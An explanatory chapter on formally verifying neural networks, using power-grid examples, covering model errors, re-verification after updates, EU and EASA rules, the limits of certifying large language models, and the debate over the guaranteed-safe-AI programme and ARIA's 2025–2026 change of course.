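A network that sets every generator to zero never exceeds an upper limit on generation, and it leaves everyone without power. Any operator would notice that failure, but subtler ones that the certificate doesn't cover are easy to overlook.

In the triangular grid from the section on power grids, the best schedule for a load of 150 MW has the cheap generator producing 90 MW and the expensive one 60 MW. The direct line then carries exactly its limit of 80 MW, so a certificate that no line is overloaded could be correct. If the direct line fails, the whole 150 MW has to reach the load over a single remaining line, which also has a limit of 80 MW. Operators commonly run grids to survive the loss of any one line, and under that rule this grid can serve only 80 MW. The inspector can add the rule to the certificate, but each possible outage has its own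 flow equations and limits to prove.

Engineers can close this gap because they already know the rule and can write it down. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that writing such specifications is routine for automated controllers and becomes harder as systems work in more open-ended settings. Sometimes a simpler stand-in for the real aim is good enough, but people who know the grid have to decide when it is, because the verifier cannot determine this.

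### Errors in the physical model

The same triangle shows the effect of a small modelling error. Its three lines were assumed to be identical, which gave a flow of $(D+g)/3$ on the direct line for a load $D$ and cheap generation $g$. If the direct line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current, is really 10% lower, the flow rises to $(D+g)/2.9$. The optimal schedule keeps $D+g$ at 240 MW for every load between 120 and 160 MW, so the line carries 82.8 MW at these loads, although the certificate's figure of 80 MW is correct for the assumed grid.

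An inspector who knows roughly how wrong the model may be can include that error in the proof. If the divisor may lie anywhere between 2.9 and 3.1, the certified violation becomes 2.8 MW and holds for every grid in that range. The proof doesn't cover errors that nobody thought of, but a second kind of monitor helps with these. Ammann lists run-time checks of whether incoming observations fit the mathematical model of the environment. In the plant-error example from the section on closed-loop stability, the model predicts a move from 4 to 3.8 but the real system moves to 4.2, so such a check would need only one step to raise an alarm.

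### A true bound that is too large

An operator can accept a certified violation if there is enough margin for it. If a generator can produce 56 MW and its official limit is 50 MW, a violation proven to be at most 5 MW does no damage. The voltage bound of 0.35 per unit for the 793-bus grid is too large to accept in this way, since operators usually keep voltages within about 0.1 per unit of nominal.

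Such a bound can't support approval, even though it may simply be loose. The developer can give the verifier more time, have it check a smaller domain, or train a different network, which would need a new certificate.

### Re-verification after an update

Retraining a network or rounding its weights voids the certificate, but the work done to produce it can still help verify the changed network. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, reuse the list of cases into which the verifier split the original problem.

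The toy network shows why this works. Its proof needs two cases, one with the second neuron inactive and one with it active. After rounding moves the kink to 86 MW, as in the earlier example, the network is still linear in each case, so the verifier can reuse the split instead of searching for a good one again. Recomputing the bound in each case gives the new maximum of 56 MW. This method assumes nothing about the new network, so the new bound is as sound as one computed from scratch.

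Their tool, IVAN, also drops splits that helped little the first time. In their example with four neurons, a fresh proof for the updated network needs nine bound computations, while starting from the old cases takes five and starting from the pruned list takes three. The average speedup was 2.4 times on image classifiers and 3.8 times on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and the largest in a single case was 43 times. The method requires the updated network to have the same architecture, and its advantage depends on the two networks behaving similarly.

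*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) deals with cases where the question changes but the network stays the same. Its verifier records combinations of neuron states that it has ruled out. These stay ruled out if the inspector later shrinks the domain or asks only about larger violations, as happens repeatedly in a binary search. Reusing the records sped up verification by a factor of up to 1.9. They do not carry over to a retrained network.

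For the small grid networks, computing a new certificate takes minutes on a laptop, so making it two or three times faster hardly matters. Waiting for someone to approve the updated model is more likely to cause a delay.

### What European product rules ask for

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity. A neural network that only proposes schedules may not count as a safety component, and so may not be high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For systems in critical infrastructure, the provider does this without an outside inspector.

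These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

Article 15 of the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It neither requires nor excludes formal verification, so a provider could include a certified bound in the technical documentation as evidence of robustness. A bound on violations would not help the provider meet the other requirements, such as those on training data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

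The Act also requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification." If a system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. Legal approval can therefore remain valid after an update that voids the mathematical certificate. A provider who relied on a certificate for the first assessment would be wise to include re-verification in the documented plan.

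The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing separate rules for aviation in response to the Act's high-risk requirements, according to its rulemaking plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. It is building on its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which covers AI that assists a person (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with one (Level 2). EASA published a first proposal in November 2025 that deals with AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would carry the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation.

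EASA's framework sets objectives and lets applicants choose their tools, which can include formal verification. In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined whether formal methods could help meet EASA's objectives on the stability of the learning algorithm and of the trained model. The trained model's stability is much easier to prove than the algorithm's, given the limit that Kim and Barber found on testing a training procedure. The project was a research contract, so a favourable finding would not mean that any aircraft system had been approved.

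The international standards bodies have been the most specific about the method. The second part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, on the robustness of neural networks, sets out a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods to prove robustness properties (ISO/IEC, 2023). The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. Under the AI Act, a provider who follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers, but an international standard does not have this effect by itself. When the project began, BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 24029-2* defined robustness as maintaining performance "under any conditions". A certificate proves less than this, because it holds only on its stated domain.

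Whichever rules apply, a regulator also has to know that the proof is about the product under review. Ammann treats this as an open problem for proofs that pass between organisations. If the regulator has the network as a file, it can compare a digital fingerprint of the weights with the one in the certificate. If the model runs on a vendor's server, the user sees only its answers, and the vendor could have changed the model since the proof was made.

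### Why large language models have no comparable certificate

A large language model is also a fixed function once training ends, and it has a kind of certificate that holds for every input but is useless. Its outputs are probabilities for the next word fragment, so anyone can prove that they lie between 0 and 1. The example comes from *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a maintainer of Hypothesis, a widely used library for testing software.

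The speaker first objects that language models are too large for anything stronger. Even a small one has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million parameters, and some of the problems for that network allowed only one pixel to change, whereas a useful domain for a language model would allow almost the entire input to change.

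Such a domain is easy to define but enormous. With 100,000 possible word fragments, there are $10^{5000}$ prompts of 1,000 fragments each. A bound covering all of them would have to hold for every subject, language and line of argument, and the looseness that builds up over layers would almost certainly make it worthless. Verifiers can certify small classifiers against small changes to a single sentence, but users' prompts vary much more than that.

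Harm is even harder to specify, because nobody has a formula for it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the reader and the world that are not in the text. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" is harmful, but then the inspector would need a reliable way to read beliefs from the weights. People also disagree about borderline cases.

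Misinformation poses the same difficulty. Dickson (2024) points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context, and that a chatbot's developer cannot know whether an answer will end up in a private email or a political speech.

Developers can guarantee that a model follows some narrow rules. For example, they can filter a chatbot's output so that it never prints any of 500 listed words, much as a clamp guarantees a generator limit. The filter alone provides this guarantee, so verifying the network adds nothing to it.

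### The programme for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way round these obstacles in 2024. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee produced from three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

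A grid certificate already has this form, with the flow equations as its world model and the list of limits as its specification. The proposal extends the form to systems whose surroundings include people, markets or living cells. It also allows weaker guarantees than a proof, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm.

The verifier can check the system's output instead of the system itself, so the system's size is no longer a problem. A conventional program can quickly check one schedule against a grid's limits, whatever produced the schedule. An AI with a trillion parameters could propose a plan and a proof, and a small trusted program would check the proof before anyone carried out the plan. The remaining difficulty is in the world model and the specification.

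They rank world models and specifications by how much safety each would give. World models range from none, through simulators that nobody can interpret, to models that experts have fully audited and models proven to follow from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the impressions of human judges to a complete statement of everything people might want. Grid certificates use hand-written rules for a few limited properties, which fall in the lower half of the specification scale.

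Human behaviour is especially hard to model because an accurate model of a person would itself be a general intelligence. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible actions for each person and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. Like the relaxations verifiers use for neurons, this set can include cases that would never occur, so a safe system may fail verification. A slow delivery robot can allow for a pedestrian stepping out at any moment because it can stop in time. But if a chatbot had to allow for every use a reader might make of its answer, hardly any answer would pass.

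### The dispute over world models

Dickson accepts that formal verification works on software. Engineers used it on the program that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 to show that bugs would not make the program fail, but this did not guarantee that the rover would land. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even a perfect proof about the software would leave the other 80%.

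Dickson argues that an accurate world model is out of reach for the gravest threats. Proving that a new virus is harmless would require simulating its effect on a human body over years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single minimal cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. The data to start such a simulation are also missing. A Google project took years to map about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

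*Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that a proof relative to a world model shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world. The speaker would rather spend that effort listing specific threats and asking why each would or would not cause trouble.

In a reply published with Dickson's essay, a reader objects that Dickson attacks a more ambitious claim than the one proposed. The proposal was for DNA-making machines that provably cannot make certain known pathogens, which requires comparing sequences, not simulating bodies. The correction is fair, but a machine that refuses everything on a list will still make a dangerous sequence that is not on it, and new pathogens are a large part of what people fear from AI in biology. The specifications that engineers can write therefore leave out many of the threats, and covering those threats would require the biology that Dickson says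 is missing.

Dalrymple and colleagues had replies of their own. One is that the guarantee can include doubt about the model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan proven safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

This is correct, but the model has to be very good. For a grid operator who computes 105,120 schedules a year, as in the earlier example, $\epsilon$ must be below about one in ten million to give a 99% chance that the model holds all year. To establish that with 95% confidence by observation alone, the operator would have to watch the model hold without failure for about 300 years. Physical theory can supply much of this confidence for a power line, but there is no comparable theory for the behaviour of a crowd.

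They also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI would need one to carry out complicated dangerous plans. But a plan can succeed with a model that is accurate only about the path the plan follows, while verification requires a model that is accurate about every way the plan might do harm. People might also be unable to audit the AI's model.

The last reply is the most persuasive, that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world and a world model at least makes them explicit.

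General doubt about models is a me-too objection, meaning that it counts equally against testing, threat modelling and every other method. The critics can accept this and still ask whether a proof based on shaky assumptions adds enough to be worth the effort.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark proposes making it illegal to release artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. To show that proofs are feasible, he describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted a Python program from the network, and a verification tool proved that the program adds all numbers correctly. The proof covers the extracted program, so the user has to run that program instead of the network for the proof to apply. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* doubts that explicit software can match machine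 learning at the tasks where machine learning is strongest.

### ARIA's change of course in 2025 and 2026

ARIA's £59 million programme set out to test these ideas. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

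In November 2025 the programme dropped an £18 million award for specialised machine learning and put the money into tools for writing and checking proofs. David Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the needed skills anyway. The programme later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids, though the first round continued. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives cybersecurity as the new focus. In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann concedes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

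The new focus suits the method because a firewall, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration, has a precise job and a world model that mostly describes other software. There is also a precedent, though it involved conventional programs written by people. In an earlier American military programme, formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, among them a helicopter that carries a crew.

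Faster progress in AI affects only part of the dispute. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proving theorems, but doubted that it would soon help with modelling the world. ARIA's change of plan fits this distinction because it moved money from physical systems to proofs, though ARIA's stated reason was urgency. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

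The programme still includes neural networks that control physical systems among its aims. Ammann writes that directly proving that a network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible, and proposes learned certificates such as neural Lyapunov functions, which are hard to find but much easier to check. The programme runs until the end of 2027. One of its applied teams, which works on pharmaceutical supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes they described. It is now working with companies to build and test systems based on those models.
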